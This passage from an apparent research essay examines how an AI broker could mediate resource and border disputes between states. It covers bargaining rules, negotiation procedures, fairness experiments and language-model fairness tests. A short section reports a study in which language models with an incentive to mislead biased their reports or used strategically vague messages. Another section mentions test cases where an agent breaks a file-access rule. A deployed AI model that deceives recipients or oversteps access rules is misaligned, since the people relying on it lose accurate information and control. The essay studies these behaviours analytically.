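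The broker could also ask each state only which of two drafts it prefers, not how strongly. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) finds that when participants can misstate only the direction of their preferences, training on such comparisons approaches a vote on each issue in which no one gains by lying. But a broker needs to know how strongly each state cares about each issue to find trades. In the 80–20 example, both states want both issues, so voting on the issues separately would produce two ties.

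If the states negotiate through AI agents, the broker could inspect those agents. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) shows that agents that can read each other's programs can disclose private information only if the other side will not exploit it. Under certain conditions, this leads to efficient agreements without a mediator. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) argues that revealing a model's source code may be impractical. Rival states would also have security reasons to refuse.

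The truth may be fairly easy to recover from the agents' reports. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) tested eight language models that had a reason to mislead the recipient of their reports. By default, the models added a constant bias to the truth, which a recipient who knew the bias could subtract. The stronger reasoning models could also work out the vaguer messages that theory predicts for a strategic adviser, once they knew how many different messages to use. Being vague would not have benefited the models in that experiment, so it doesn't show what they would do when vagueness is to their advantage.

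Inspection is also limited because it reveals what the agent wants and believes, which may differ from what its government wants. A government that would accept 0.4 of the resource can tell its agent that anything below 0.6 is unacceptable. The agent would then sincerely report the false minimum, and a search of its code and reasoning would show that it believes what it reports. To catch this lie, the broker needs evidence about the state itself. Satellite images can show whether A has nearly finished its canal, so some claims about no-deal payoffs are easier to check than claims about courage or priorities. Designers can make lying harder by choosing a baseline that depends on observable facts.

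## Computing the fair outcome or running a fair procedure

To apply a bargaining rule, a broker needs the states' utilities, a baseline and a list of issues, and the states can dispute or falsify all of them. Some designers would accept that risk and build a broker that computes a target deal and argues for it. Others would build one that gives both states the same access, speaking time, confidentiality and influence over drafts, and then accepts whatever deal the states sign.

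A target's main advantage is that others can check it. If the broker claims to apply the Nash solution to agreed payoffs, either state can repeat the calculation, and an auditor can compare the broker's past proposals with the formula. A target also gives the weaker state something to appeal to when the stronger one demands more. But the target depends on every contested choice used to calculate it, and an exact figure can make those choices look more settled than they are.

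A fair procedure requires less agreement in advance. The states need no shared theory of fairness, common unit or baseline, and they can consider things that the payoffs leave out, such as an apology. However, equal treatment during the talks doesn't give the states equal bargaining power. In the river dispute, A draws 0.3 of the flow without a deal and B draws 0.1, so A can more easily wait, however evenly the broker divides the speaking time. A ministry with forty water lawyers will also get more out of an hour with the broker than a ministry with two.

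The choice between these designs is less sharp than it looks, because some procedures lead to the same deal as a particular bargaining rule.

### How taking turns leads to the Nash solution

Taking turns seems fair without any theory of what the result should be. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) worked out what rational parties would agree on if they alternated offers and lost something by delaying. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) then compared two reasons for settling, impatience and the risk that talks collapse. In both cases, the result approaches a Nash solution as the pressure to settle becomes very small.

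Suppose A and B take turns proposing a division of the resource in the running example, and after each refusal the talks continue with probability *k*. If they collapse, both states get nothing. A's best proposal gives B just enough that B gains nothing by refusing, and B's best proposal does the same for A. If A proposes a share *x* for itself and B proposes a share *y* for A, then

√(1 − *x*) = *k*√(1 − *y*) and *y* = *kx*

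These equations give *x* = (1 + *k*)/(1 + *k* + *k*²).

| Chance of collapse after a refusal | A's share if A proposes first | A's share if B proposes first |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.857 | 0.429 |
| 10% | 0.701 | 0.631 |
| 1% | 0.670 | 0.663 |

Both columns approach A's Nash share of 0.667, for a reason Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) give in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*. Each state's utility under the other's proposal is *k* times its utility under its own. The two proposals therefore have the same Nash product and lie on either side of the division where the product is largest. As *k* approaches 1, both proposals converge to that division.

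A broker that only enforced turn-taking would thus lead two well-informed states to the Nash solution, which gives a smaller share to the state that fears breakdown. The state that makes the first offer also has an advantage unless each refusal carries only a small risk of breakdown, so the broker would have to toss a coin to decide who goes first or keep the gaps between offers short.

Equal turns also favor the more patient state. Suppose both states value the resource in proportion to their shares, talks never collapse, and A discounts the future at 2% a year while B discounts it at 4%. If the states make offers in quick succession, A gets two-thirds of the resource. Rubinstein's result is more extreme if each state instead loses a fixed amount for each period of delay. When A's loss per period is even slightly smaller than B's, A gets the whole resource if it proposes first. If B proposes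 first, A gets everything except a share worth one period's loss to A.

The broker could weaken the advantage of patience by adding a risk that the talks collapse. By the formulas in Binmore and colleagues' survey, a 10% annual chance that the talks end with nothing for either state would lower A's share from 0.67 to 0.54. But this risk would again favor the bolder state, so the broker would still be deciding whether to reward patience or boldness.

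The rule for when a state may leave the talks can matter as much as who takes turns making offers. If a state can leave only after refusing an offer, the model has a single result. If it can also leave as soon as the other side refuses an offer it made, it can present that offer as final, and the result depends on whether the other side believes it. With three parties, taking turns may not determine a single result. In an example by the economist Avner Shaked, three parties take turns proposing a division that all must accept. Any division can be the result if each party values a payoff in the next round at least half as much as the same payoff now.

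### An auction that leads to Kalai–Smorodinsky

*Implementing the Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solution* (Moulin, 1984) describes a different procedure, which leads to a different rule. Each party bids a probability, and the higher bidder makes the first proposal. The other party can accept it or make a counter-proposal. If the first proposer accepts the counter-proposal, a referee puts it into effect with a probability equal to the winning bid. Otherwise there is no deal.

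In the running example, a party that loses the auction can refuse the proposal and demand the whole resource. The winner would get nothing whether or not it accepted this demand, so it is assumed to accept. The winner must therefore offer the loser a utility at least equal to the winning bid. If B bids 0.5 and wins, A gets 0.5. A would do better to bid 0.51, because giving B a utility of 0.51 takes only 26% of the resource and leaves A with 74%. But if B bids 0.7, A should let B win and collect 0.7.

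The bids settle where neither state cares whether it wins. If *p* is the bid, this means 1 − *p*² = *p* for A and √(1 − *p*) = *p* for B. Both give 0.618, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Binmore and colleagues question whether auctioning "fractions of a dictatorship" counts as bargaining in the usual sense.

*Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Bargaining Solutions* (Miyagawa, 2002) presents a four-stage procedure that can produce the outcome of any of three rules with one change. The first party announces a number for each party, expressed as a fraction of that party's best possible payoff. The second party may replace the pair with another that has the same score. In the last two stages, one party proposes a deal or ends the talks early, and the numbers determine what each can secure for itself. If the score is too low, the second party can take more, and if it is higher than any deal could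 reach, the first party ends up with nothing. The first party therefore announces the highest score that a deal can reach.

The designer chooses only how to calculate the score. In the running example, A gets 0.667 of the resource if the score is the product of the two numbers (the Nash solution), 0.618 if it is the smaller number (Kalai–Smorodinsky), and 0.750 if it is their sum (relative utilitarian). The choice of scoring method therefore shifts up to 13% of the resource, though a diplomat reading the rules might take it for a technicality.

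Whether parties can revise their claims can also determine which solution a procedure produces. *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems* (Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn, 2014) describes a procedure in which each party first makes a claim, then commits to a probability that the talks will fail if the other insists on its claim. The party with the lower probability proposes a compromise, which the other may accept or reject in favour of its original claim. The result is the Nash solution if the parties cannot revise their claims when they look for a compromise, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution if they can revise them freely.

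Between these extremes, a negotiator does better with more freedom to revise a claim. So a rule that lets both states revise their claims could still favour the one whose parliament allows it to back down.

These procedures need less information than a broker that computes the deal. Goel and Krishnaswamy (2018) point out in *Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution* that the designer need not know the parties' preferences, but the parties must know each other's. Rival states rarely have that knowledge. Most of these procedures also assume that each party's best outcome leaves the others with no gain, and many need someone to enforce the result of a lottery. A broker without enforcement powers could not make a state accept a 38% chance of no deal after its rival had agreed to terms.

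The states would not necessarily find it easier to agree on a procedure than on a deal. Rasmusen's *Back to Bargaining Basics* (2018) observes that getting the parties to agree on a mechanism "is itself a bargaining problem". Once A's advisers work out that adding the numbers gives A the largest share, they will argue for addition. Treating the states alike is also not enough to make a procedure good. *Randomized dictatorship and the Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solution* points out that, before the coin toss in a random dictatorship, both parties would be better off with the Nash or the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

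### What mediators mean by impartiality

Professional mediators usually define fairness by their own conduct. Under the United Nations' 2012 Guidance for Effective Mediation, a mediator should run a balanced process, treat all parties fairly and have no material interest in the outcome. The mediator should also be able to talk to everyone needed to resolve the conflict, and should hand over to someone else if unable to stay impartial.

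The guidance distinguishes impartiality from neutrality because a UN mediator has to uphold certain principles and may need to tell the parties so. The UN will not endorse an amnesty for genocide or war crimes, even if both sides want one. Its standard is therefore mostly procedural but rules out some outcomes. An AI broker that followed this standard would need a list of terms it would never draft, and somebody other than the two governments might have to write that list.

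The requirement to have no material interest can also be hard for an AI broker to meet. The program itself would not benefit from controlling a port, but the company that built it has a home state, a regulator and perhaps defence contracts. Giving A and B equal speaking time would not remove the company's interests.

The single-text method, which Roger Fisher and William Ury described in *Getting to Yes* (1981), is a common way to put procedural fairness into practice. The mediator asks both sides about their interests, writes one draft that belongs to neither, and asks them to criticise it without asking either to accept it. The mediator then revises the draft and repeats the process until they can find no further improvements, and only then asks both sides to accept or reject it. The American team at Camp David in 1978 went through about 23 drafts this way. The parties don't have to defend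 rival drafts, and an AI broker could complete many more rounds in the same time.

The method is good at removing waste but gives little guidance once none is left. Suppose the draft in the running example gives A 30% of the resource. A will say this is too little, B will say it is too much, and no change would please both. The same is true of a draft that gives A 70%. If the mediator makes only changes that both sides welcome, the first efficient draft becomes final, and whoever wrote it has chosen the deal. To change that draft, the mediator needs a way to weigh one side's objections against the other's, which bargaining rules provide.

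### A mediator that asks only for preferred changes

*Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (Gupta, Karabag and colleagues, 2025) turns this kind of redrafting into an algorithm with an explicit way of weighing objections. The algorithm treats the terms of a deal as numbers, such as the percentage of a river's flow that each state gets, without measuring how much anyone values them.

1. The mediator finds out which terms each party would like best.
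2. It shows each party small changes to the current draft and asks whether each change is better, worse or equally good. From the answers, it estimates the direction in which that party would most like the terms to move.
3. It adds these directions together, giving more weight to a party whose favourite terms are further from the draft.
4. It changes the draft slightly in the combined direction and repeats the process in smaller and smaller steps until the parties' pulls cancel out.

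In the running example, A and B each want the whole resource. When A's share is *x*, A pulls with strength 1 − *x* and B pulls the other way with strength *x*, so the draft stops at an equal split. Without these distance weights, the two pulls would be equally strong everywhere and the draft would stay wherever it started. Gupta and colleagues find the same fault in two earlier algorithms that looked only for changes both parties would welcome.

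The equal split does not depend on how much B fears breakdown, but the Nash solution does. It gives A half of the resource if B is risk-neutral and two-thirds if B has square-root utility. In both cases B prefers a larger share to a smaller one, so B gives the same answers to every question about which division it prefers. A mediator therefore cannot tell from these answers which division is the Nash solution. Gupta and colleagues use this kind of argument to prove that no method that relies on such answers can find the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution in general.

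This approach will appeal to anyone who objects to giving B a worse deal because it is afraid. Parties also gain nothing by misreporting how intense their preferences are, because the algorithm uses only the direction of those preferences. In one simulation, ten agents chose positions on a plane, and half of them had their utility numbers distorted without any change in what they preferred. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions shifted in favour of those agents, while the new algorithm's result stayed the same.

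The algorithm's updates also don't account for what the parties would get without a deal. If A could get 0.7 of the resource elsewhere, the algorithm would still stop at 0.5, and A would refuse. The broker would have to add a minimum share for each party to prevent this.

The result also depends on how the mediator measures the terms. Suppose A and B dispute a strip of land 100 kilometres wide, and each wants the border at the other's edge. If the draft defines the border by its distance from one edge, the algorithm stops at 50 kilometres. If it defines the border by the number of people on each side, the algorithm stops where the two populations are equal, which may be 10 kilometres from one edge. A state can also move the result by claiming to want more than it does. If A says it wants the border 40 kilometres beyond the strip, and the mediator believes it, the compromise moves 20 kilometres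 in A's favour.

In a second simulation, ten investors with different horizons and tolerances for risk shared a portfolio of 5 to 50 stocks. The mediator asked each investor between 1 and 10,000 questions per round. It needed more questions for an accurate result when there were more stocks, although even a few questions usually brought the portfolio closer to the right one. No foreign minister would answer thousands of questions about tiny changes to a treaty, so each state would need an AI system to answer for it, and the result would depend on how accurately that system represented what its government wants. Gupta and colleagues guarantee convergence only under smoothness and convexity conditions that indivisible issues would violate.

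### Training a model to aim for the Nash solution

Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026), in *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, took the opposite approach and built the target into the system. Their diffusion model takes each party's no-deal payoff, budget and priorities, and gradually refines random numbers into a realistic pair of payoffs. In the last part of the refinement, a mathematical correction pushes the payoffs above the no-deal level and toward a larger Nash product.

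Singh and colleagues split 25,000 artificial disputes between training and testing the model, and also tested it on two collections of human negotiations. In one, CaSiNo, people divide food, water and firewood for a camping trip, and in the other, Deal or No Deal, they divide books, hats and balls. The model's score is the average Nash product of its proposals as a percentage of the average for the exact Nash solution.

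| Data | A model trained to predict the recorded payoffs | The diffusion model without the correction | The diffusion model with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial disputes | 40.10% | 24.29% | 99.45% |
| CaSiNo | 0.03% | 5.64% | 54.24% |
| Deal or No Deal | 61.83% | 67.47% | 88.67% |

With the correction, every proposal gave both parties at least their no-deal payoffs. Applying the correction at every step instead of only near the end lowered the score on artificial disputes to 59.29%.

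The low scores in the first column are a reason not to train a broker to imitate past deals. Singh and colleagues attribute them to human habits, such as accepting an early offer that leaves both sides with less than they could have had. A broker trained on old treaties might likewise learn to propose the kind of terms that delegations accept when they are tired.

The last column can make the proposals look closer to the target than they were, because the Nash product changes slowly near its peak. In the running example, a division that gives A either 24% or 95% of the resource would score about 54%. Even a score of 99.45% is consistent with any share for A from about 63% to 71%, a range nearly as wide as the gap between the Nash and utilitarian solutions. States would want to know how far the proposals were from the target and in whose favour, and an average product does not show that.

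The model also solves an easier problem than the one a broker would face. It handles only two parties and needs their true no-deal payoffs and priorities, which rival states would hide. Its output is a pair of numbers, so someone would still have to find treaty terms that produce them.

Mediator.ai, a service for ordinary disputes, starts from written agreements instead. According to its maker's launch post, *Show HN*, a language model interviews each party about what they want. Language models are poor at assigning a utility to a draft directly but good at comparing drafts, so the service estimates utilities from comparisons. It then searches for an agreement that all parties are likely to accept, using a genetic algorithm that repeatedly alters and combines the best drafts.

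This would be a useful way to search through treaty language, but the post gives no test results. As Gupta and colleagues pointed out, comparisons cannot determine the Nash solution if they involve only definite drafts and no gambles. The missing information about risk would have to come from the statistical method that converts comparisons into numbers, and a state could reasonably ask why that method should set its share. The utilities are also a weak basis for drawing a border, because they are a language model's estimate of what a party would prefer, made after one interview.

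### How AI does at running the process

Other tests examine how a mediator behaves rather than whether it reaches a target outcome. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* used a role-played dispute over a basketball jersey bought online. In each of the 164 sessions, a person recruited online played the seller and the language model GPT-4o played the buyer. The two sides negotiated over a refund, two bad reviews and apologies. They had an AI mediator based on GPT-5, a novice human mediator or no mediator.

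The AI suggested trade-offs at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the novices. Negative emotion in the sellers' messages fell from 0.24 to 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 1, after the AI stepped in, but did not fall significantly with human mediators. Fewer disputes ended without a deal with an AI mediator (47%) than with a human mediator (58%) or no mediator (54%), but these differences could easily be due to chance. When the two sides' priorities differed a lot, the AI seemed to help them gain more in total, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance.

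The experiment offers states some evidence that an AI mediator can calm an argument and point out trades, but it does not test whether the mediator is even-handed. The human mediators earned a larger bonus when the two sides achieved more of their possible joint gains and no bonus if talks failed, so they had no financial incentive to divide those gains fairly. The setting also differed from talks between states, because the mediators saw both sides' true priorities and only one side was human. A seller who walked away lost a few dollars, far less than a government risks when failed talks could lead to war.

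The designers told the AI to be neutral and guide the parties to a voluntary agreement, but it tended to suggest terms, which made it more like an evaluative mediator, one who proposes solutions. A broker instructed only on procedure could influence the outcome in this way by favouring some deals, with no stated target to check them against.

IFIT's 2025 test of conflict advice measured professional practice more directly. The six models averaged 27 out of 100, with scores ranging from 20.7 for DeepSeek to 37.8 for Google's Gemini. IFIT thinks developers could fix much of this by changing their models' standing instructions. Each model gave one reply per prompt, so the scores are weak evidence of how a system would perform over weeks of talks with two governments. But designers could apply the scoring method to transcripts of a broker's sessions and compare how the broker treated the two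 sides.

Mediation Magazine's *MedAItion* describes a commercial mediation platform on which an AI puts proposals to the parties, who vote on them. People who tried an early version said they would be more comfortable with a human involved, so the company rebuilt the platform for professional mediators, who decide when to step in. The supervising mediator can see everything, including the private feedback each side gives the AI. Two companies might accept this, but rival states would have to find a person whom both trusted with their secrets, and the difficulty of doing so might be why they considered an AI broker.

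A computed figure can also help without becoming the broker's proposal. The Program on Negotiation's *AI Mediation* describes a case in which the parties disliked leaving their settlement to ChatGPT, so they negotiated one themselves. They waited until after signing to ask what figure it had recommended, and both were still satisfied with their own deal. A broker for states could similarly calculate a target before the talks, seal it, and disclose it after the signing. The states could then see whether a supposedly fair process had drifted far from the rule they had endorsed. But they would have to weigh this check against the loss of secrecy, because the target, like a proposal, could reveal what each had told the broker.

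## Which divisions people and language models accept as fair

A broker that cannot enforce its proposals needs people to think the terms fair enough to sign. Since the 1970s, experimenters have let volunteers bargain over real money and compared the results with the divisions that bargaining solutions prescribe. The volunteers usually equalise what each side visibly receives, which the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions do only in special cases.

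### Splitting a dollar

Nydegger and Owen (1974), in *Two-Person Bargaining*, had 30 pairs of male students bargain face to face and let each pair keep the money if they could agree how to divide it. Ten pairs had a dollar to divide. Another ten had a dollar but could give the first student no more than 60 cents. The other ten had 60 poker chips, each worth two cents to the first student and one cent to the second. The table lists the first student's payoff first, in cents.

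| Task | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Result in all ten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dollar | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| One dollar with the 60-cent limit | 50, 50 | 37.5, 62.5 | 50, 50 |
| 60 chips | 60, 30 | 60, 30 | 40, 40 |

The limit made no difference, which fits the Nash solution's independence of irrelevant alternatives and contradicts the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The division of chips contradicts both solutions. Both are scale invariant, so they would give each student 30 chips, but every pair gave 40 chips to the student whose chips were worth less. The egalitarian solution fits all three results if both students' gains are measured in cents.

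This equality reduced the pair's total earnings from a possible $1.20 to 80 cents. If the first student had cashed all the chips and shared the money equally, each would have had 60 cents, but the rules did not allow side payments, and no pair asked about them.

The Nash solution is defined in terms of utilities, not cents, so a defender could say that the chips did not test it. In *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, Roth and Malouf (1982) describe their 1979 experiment, which answers this objection. Pairs of players bargained through computer terminals over lottery tickets. A player with 40% of the tickets had a 40% chance of winning a prize and otherwise won nothing. If winning nothing has a utility of 0 and winning the prize has a utility of 1, that chance has a utility of exactly 0.4, whatever the player's attitude to risk. A bigger prize changes only the scale, so the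 Nash solution always divides the tickets equally.

In one game, one player could win $1.25 and the other $3.75. Among the 11 pairs who knew both prizes, the player with the smaller prize got about 67% of the lottery tickets on average. Equal expected winnings would have required 75%. Among the eight pairs in which each player knew only their own prize, the player with the smaller prize got about 49%.

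When players could not see each other's prizes, their agreements seemed consistent with scale invariance, but they may just have split equally the one thing they could both see. Roth and Malouf's next experiment supports that explanation, because players systematically violated scale invariance even when they did not know each other's prizes.

A broker can change what the parties will accept by choosing which figures to show them. The CSIS simulator for Ukraine displays a satisfaction score for each party. Negotiators who see such scores may try to equalise them, although equal scores need not mean equal benefits.

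### When the two sides are not in equal positions

*Bargaining Under Liquidity Constraints* (Duffy, Lebeau and Puzzello, 2021) compared the Nash and egalitarian solutions where they differ sharply. Students in California bargained as buyers and sellers over how much the seller would produce and how many tokens the buyer would pay. They had up to two minutes to bargain in each of 30 rounds, and average earnings ranged from about $18 to $33 a session.

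Some buyers had too few tokens to pay for the most valuable trade. Once such a buyer has offered every token, any further output benefits the buyer at the seller's expense. The Nash solution still includes a good deal of this extra output because the buyer gains so much from it. The egalitarian solution sets output at the level where both gain the same amount.

| Buyer's tokens | Buyer's share of the gains: Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian | Observed |
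|---|---|---|---|---|
| 315 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60 | 64% | 65% | 50% | 50% |
| 30 | 74% | 76% | 50% | 52% |

Steinerberger cites this experiment as evidence that people prefer something closer to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, but Duffy and colleagues did not test that rule. The table's figures for that rule follow from the experiment's payoff formulas, and they are even further from the results than the Nash figures. Equality again reduced total gains, which with 30 tokens were over a quarter smaller than under the Nash solution, because the pairs produced only about half as much as it recommends.

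Both sides in that experiment got nothing if they failed to agree, so equal gains and equal payoffs were the same thing. *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining* (Navarro and Veszteg, 2020) reports an experiment that separated the two, with 210 people in Paris and Tokyo, nearly all students. Each pair had five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens and could chat and make offers freely. The experimenters then bought the eggs for one euro cent each in Paris and one yen each in Tokyo. Over 12 rounds, they varied how many eggs each player's hens laid, the tax on earnings and how many hens each player would keep without a deal.

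In one round, the first player's hens laid two eggs each and the second player's laid one. Without a deal, the first player would keep 90 hens and the second 30.

| Outcome | First player's earnings | Second player's earnings |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 180 | 30 |
| Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky | 210 | 45 |
| Egalitarian (equal gains) | 200 | 50 |
| No-deal payoffs as floors on an equal split | 180 | 60 |
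| Equal earnings | 100 | 100 |

In this round, about two-thirds of the agreements in Paris and 38% of those in Tokyo paid a player less than no deal would have. Equal earnings were the most common agreement across all the rounds, but they were much less common in rounds where they left one player below the no-deal payoff. Most of the other agreements in those rounds gave both players at least their no-deal payoffs.

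The equal split with floors, which Navarro and Veszteg call "deal-me-out", was closest to the agreements on average. The egalitarian solution came next, and the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions did poorly. This supports the outside-option principle, under which a party's fallback matters only when an equal split would give that party less than the fallback.

About 14% of pairs reached no deal. In 64% of these failures, the player with the worse fallback refused to earn less than the other player, even when the other's first offer was better for them than no deal. A state in the weaker position might likewise reject a proposal that would benefit it, so giving both states at least as much as they would get without a deal does not guarantee that they will agree.

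In *Efficiency versus Equality in Bargaining* (Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen, 2018), pairs chose among two or three fixed deals, and many chose an unequal deal with the largest total over an equal one that was also efficient. Players are also less inclined to divide equally when they earn a better fallback by doing well at a task than when they get it by chance. Results closer to the Nash solution, or to a split in proportion to the fallbacks, are more common when fallbacks are earned.

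### The same numbers as needs and as tastes

People also judge a division by the reasons behind the payoffs. In *On Dividing Justly*, Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984) asked young men and women how to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados between Jones and Smith. Jones's body gets 100 milligrams of a vitamin from each grapefruit and none from avocados. Smith's gets 50 milligrams from each grapefruit and each avocado. Both men care only about the vitamin.

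Most respondents (82%) chose to give Jones eight grapefruit and Smith everything else, which provides each with 800 milligrams. Only 2% chose to give Jones all the grapefruit, which is the division under both the Nash and utilitarian solutions when gains are measured from zero.

Other respondents read about tastes instead. Jones would pay up to $1 a pound for grapefruit and nothing for avocados, while Smith would pay up to 50 cents a pound for either. The answers changed even though the numbers were the same, and they changed even more in a version where Smith's figure was 20 cents instead of 50.

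| Version | Respondents | Equal benefit to each | All the grapefruit to Jones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs, Smith at 50 | 163 | 82% | 2% |
| Tastes, Smith at 50 | 122 | 28% | 35% |
| Needs, Smith at 20 | 146 | 82% | 3% |
| Tastes, Smith at 20 | 102 | 6% | 47% |

Respondents gave Smith more fruit to make up for it when his body used the fruit less well, but hardly anyone did so when he merely liked it less. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Jones eight grapefruit in all four versions. This division equalises the benefit when Smith's figure is 50. When his figure was 20, only 7% of respondents chose it in the version about needs and 28% in the version about tastes.

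These results count against every rule that depends only on utilities, because such a rule must give the same division in both versions. When Smith's figure is 20, a rule that equalises the benefits would match the judgement of 82% of respondents in one version and 6% in the other.

A defender of the bargaining solutions could reply that respondents did not think the utilities were the same. They may have treated vitamins as a good measure of benefit and willingness to pay as a poor one. This is a reasonable defence of the egalitarian and utilitarian solutions, which could be applied with a better unit, but a weaker defence of the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, because they are scale-invariant.

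A broker could instead label each claim as a need or a taste and use a different rule for each. Yaari and Bar-Hillel think this could work for invented cases but that most real claims mix the two, as with a sculptor whose art requires very expensive materials. A state that wants a port for both grain imports and warships presents the same difficulty, and it has a strong incentive to emphasize the grain.

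Respondents did not always choose to meet both people's needs equally. In another version, Smith's body got only 9.1 milligrams from each fruit, so equal benefit left Jones with two grapefruit. Only 38% of 52 respondents chose this division. All these respondents were judging other people's shares and had nothing to lose, so their answers are better evidence of what outsiders would call just than of what a party would agree to.

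### What language models choose

An AI broker may favor some divisions over others even if its designers never give it a formula. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) asked four models, now well out of date, for the fairest way to divide a few indivisible items, and compared their answers with people's.

Fairness standards often conflict in such problems. In one of the paper's examples, one person values three items at 45, 20 and 35, and another values them at 35, 40 and 25. The division with the largest total value gives them 80 and 40. The division that does most for the worse-off person gives them 45 and 65. They can get equal payoffs of 35 each only by throwing an item away.

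People often chose the most equal division, but the models rarely did unless it was also envy-free, meaning that nobody would prefer another person's share. In some problems, money could have been used to reduce the inequality, but only GPT-4o made much use of it. When GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to pick the fairest division from a list, they consistently picked the equal one. A broker built on such a model might therefore draft an unequal deal and then rank an equal one above it.

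Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.6-Terra. They gave each model the role of one of four pirates sharing ten items and asked it about its own share. Each model answered the same 1,500 questions that 150 people had answered. Models in the main set gave the same answer as the matching person 55% to 67% of the time, and GPT-5.6-Terra did so 61% of the time. The small Phi-4 came closest, so greater capability did not make the models' answers more like people's.

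The models were less likely than people to accept shares that were not envy-free. They also almost never accepted a swap that made them worse off but helped another pirate, though people sometimes did.

The models' pattern of judgements largely held when the story changed from pirates to siblings, competitors or refugees, but it was more sensitive to how the question was asked. Han and colleagues examined the written reasoning of three models that could see everyone's share. When asked whether their own share was acceptable, the models mostly checked whether it was at least a quarter of the total value or whether anyone else's share was worth more to them. When asked whether to keep their share or swap it, they mostly looked for the highest payoff. The same model could therefore give two foreign ministries different verdicts on the same treaty if they asked in different ways.

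After training on people's answers, two models learned to repeat the most common answer instead of reflecting the range of human judgements. Han and colleagues suspect that the available data are too limited. Neither study gave the parties a fallback outside the division, so the results do not show which of the four bargaining rules a model would follow.

Another approach is to tell the model to simulate a negotiation among everyone affected and find the solution with the greatest mutual benefit. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) tests a prompt of this kind, called "virtual bargaining". The paper proposes that AI systems should approximate the agreements that rational parties would reach, and suggests the Nash product as one measure of the ideal. In one type of test case, an AI agent must decide whether to open a protected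 file belonging to a colleague it cannot reach.

Models with this prompt were nearly always right, even in 120 hard cases where breaking a rule would benefit everyone. Models told to reason from rules did much worse on those cases but wrote far less. Another prompt let models choose between the two methods, and they stayed accurate while writing less than models with the first prompt.

The scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because Levine and colleagues wrote the correct answers themselves and used virtual bargaining to decide the hard ones. The test also covers only whether an action is acceptable, not how to divide a benefit. A broker with this prompt would still have to choose among all the deals that benefit both states, and might choose differently each time.

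### From students to governments

The people in the bargaining experiments were mostly students playing for small sums of their own money. In the Paris round above, a player who accepted equal earnings gave up 80 cents. A minister who made a similar concession over a river would be giving up other people's water and would be criticized for it by political opponents. A broker should not expect governments to go below their floors as readily as students do.

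Domestic pressure could also make equality more important. A government has to defend the deal to people who may never see the payoff estimates but can see on a map how the territory was divided. Those people may reject terms that leave their country with visibly less than its rival, even if the alternative is worse, as many players with poor fallbacks did. Governments also rarely think they hold their territory by luck, so experiments in which players earned their positions may be a better guide to governments' behaviour than those that assigned positions at random.

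The largest difference between laboratory bargaining and bargaining between rival states is that states can use force. In the laboratory, the experimenter sets and pays the no-deal payoffs. Players cannot improve their fallback by arming, or take back by force what they conceded in the agreement. A closer test would have delegates bargain for groups that could vote down the result, and would let either side pay to damage the other if talks failed.
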